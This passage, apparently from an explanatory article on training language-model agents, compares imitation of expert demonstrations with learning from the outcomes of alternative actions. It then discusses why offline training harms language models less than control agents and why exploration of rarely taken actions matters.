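| Online shopping | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Realistic websites | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Both methods beat imitation in all eight environments and with all three models in the main tests. On household tasks unlike those in training, the success rate rose from 63.3% to 78.1% with predictions and to 72.7% with explanations.

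Seeing the outcomes of alternative actions seems to matter. When the agent explained the expert's actions without seeing those outcomes, its success rate in online shopping fell from 47.3% to 25.0%.

In online shopping, an agent trained on its own actions and an eighth of the expert demonstrations outperformed one that imitated all of them. This reduces human work but not necessarily the total amount of training data, because the agent's own actions can outnumber the expert's by about ten to one. At that ratio, the agent would train on about 1.25 of its own actions for every expert action in the full set of demonstrations.

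These agents received only partial corrective feedback. They tried each alternative from a state the expert had reached, and the alternatives came from the policy before training. The data therefore show what happens immediately after one mistake, but not the situations that arise after several. In three environments with automatic rewards, Zhang and colleagues followed this training with ordinary reinforcement learning. The agents that had learned from outcomes still performed better at the end than those that had only imitated the expert.

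### Where the analogy with control tasks breaks down

Bootstrapping can't explain the gap that Tang and colleagues found between online and offline training, because the loss functions they tested treat a whole response as one action and involve no bootstrapping. The performance of Ostrovski and colleagues' agents had also collapsed even when trained without bootstrapping.

However, offline training harms language models much less. Tandem agents often failed to learn their games at all, whereas the language model trained on data that were never refreshed still improved on its starting point. That model was already competent before this training, and DPO discourages large departures from a reference model, which works like pessimism.

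New data also cost far less for language models than for robots. A language model can write thousands of answers to a maths problem without breaking anything, so developers have less reason to ask whether 5% or 10% of new data would be enough. Agents that use websites or software are closer to robots, since their actions can have lasting effects. Zhang and colleagues needed environments in which the agent could try several actions from the same state, but a robot can't return a half-folded shirt to exactly the position it was in before the last move.

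Ni and colleagues point to evidence that reinforcement learning on large pretrained models often changes how likely existing behaviours are but rarely produces new ones. A good action that the model almost never takes may therefore stay undiscovered, like action C in the three-action example. They propose that offline training should leave some probability on promising actions that the data do not support, so that the agent can test them later.
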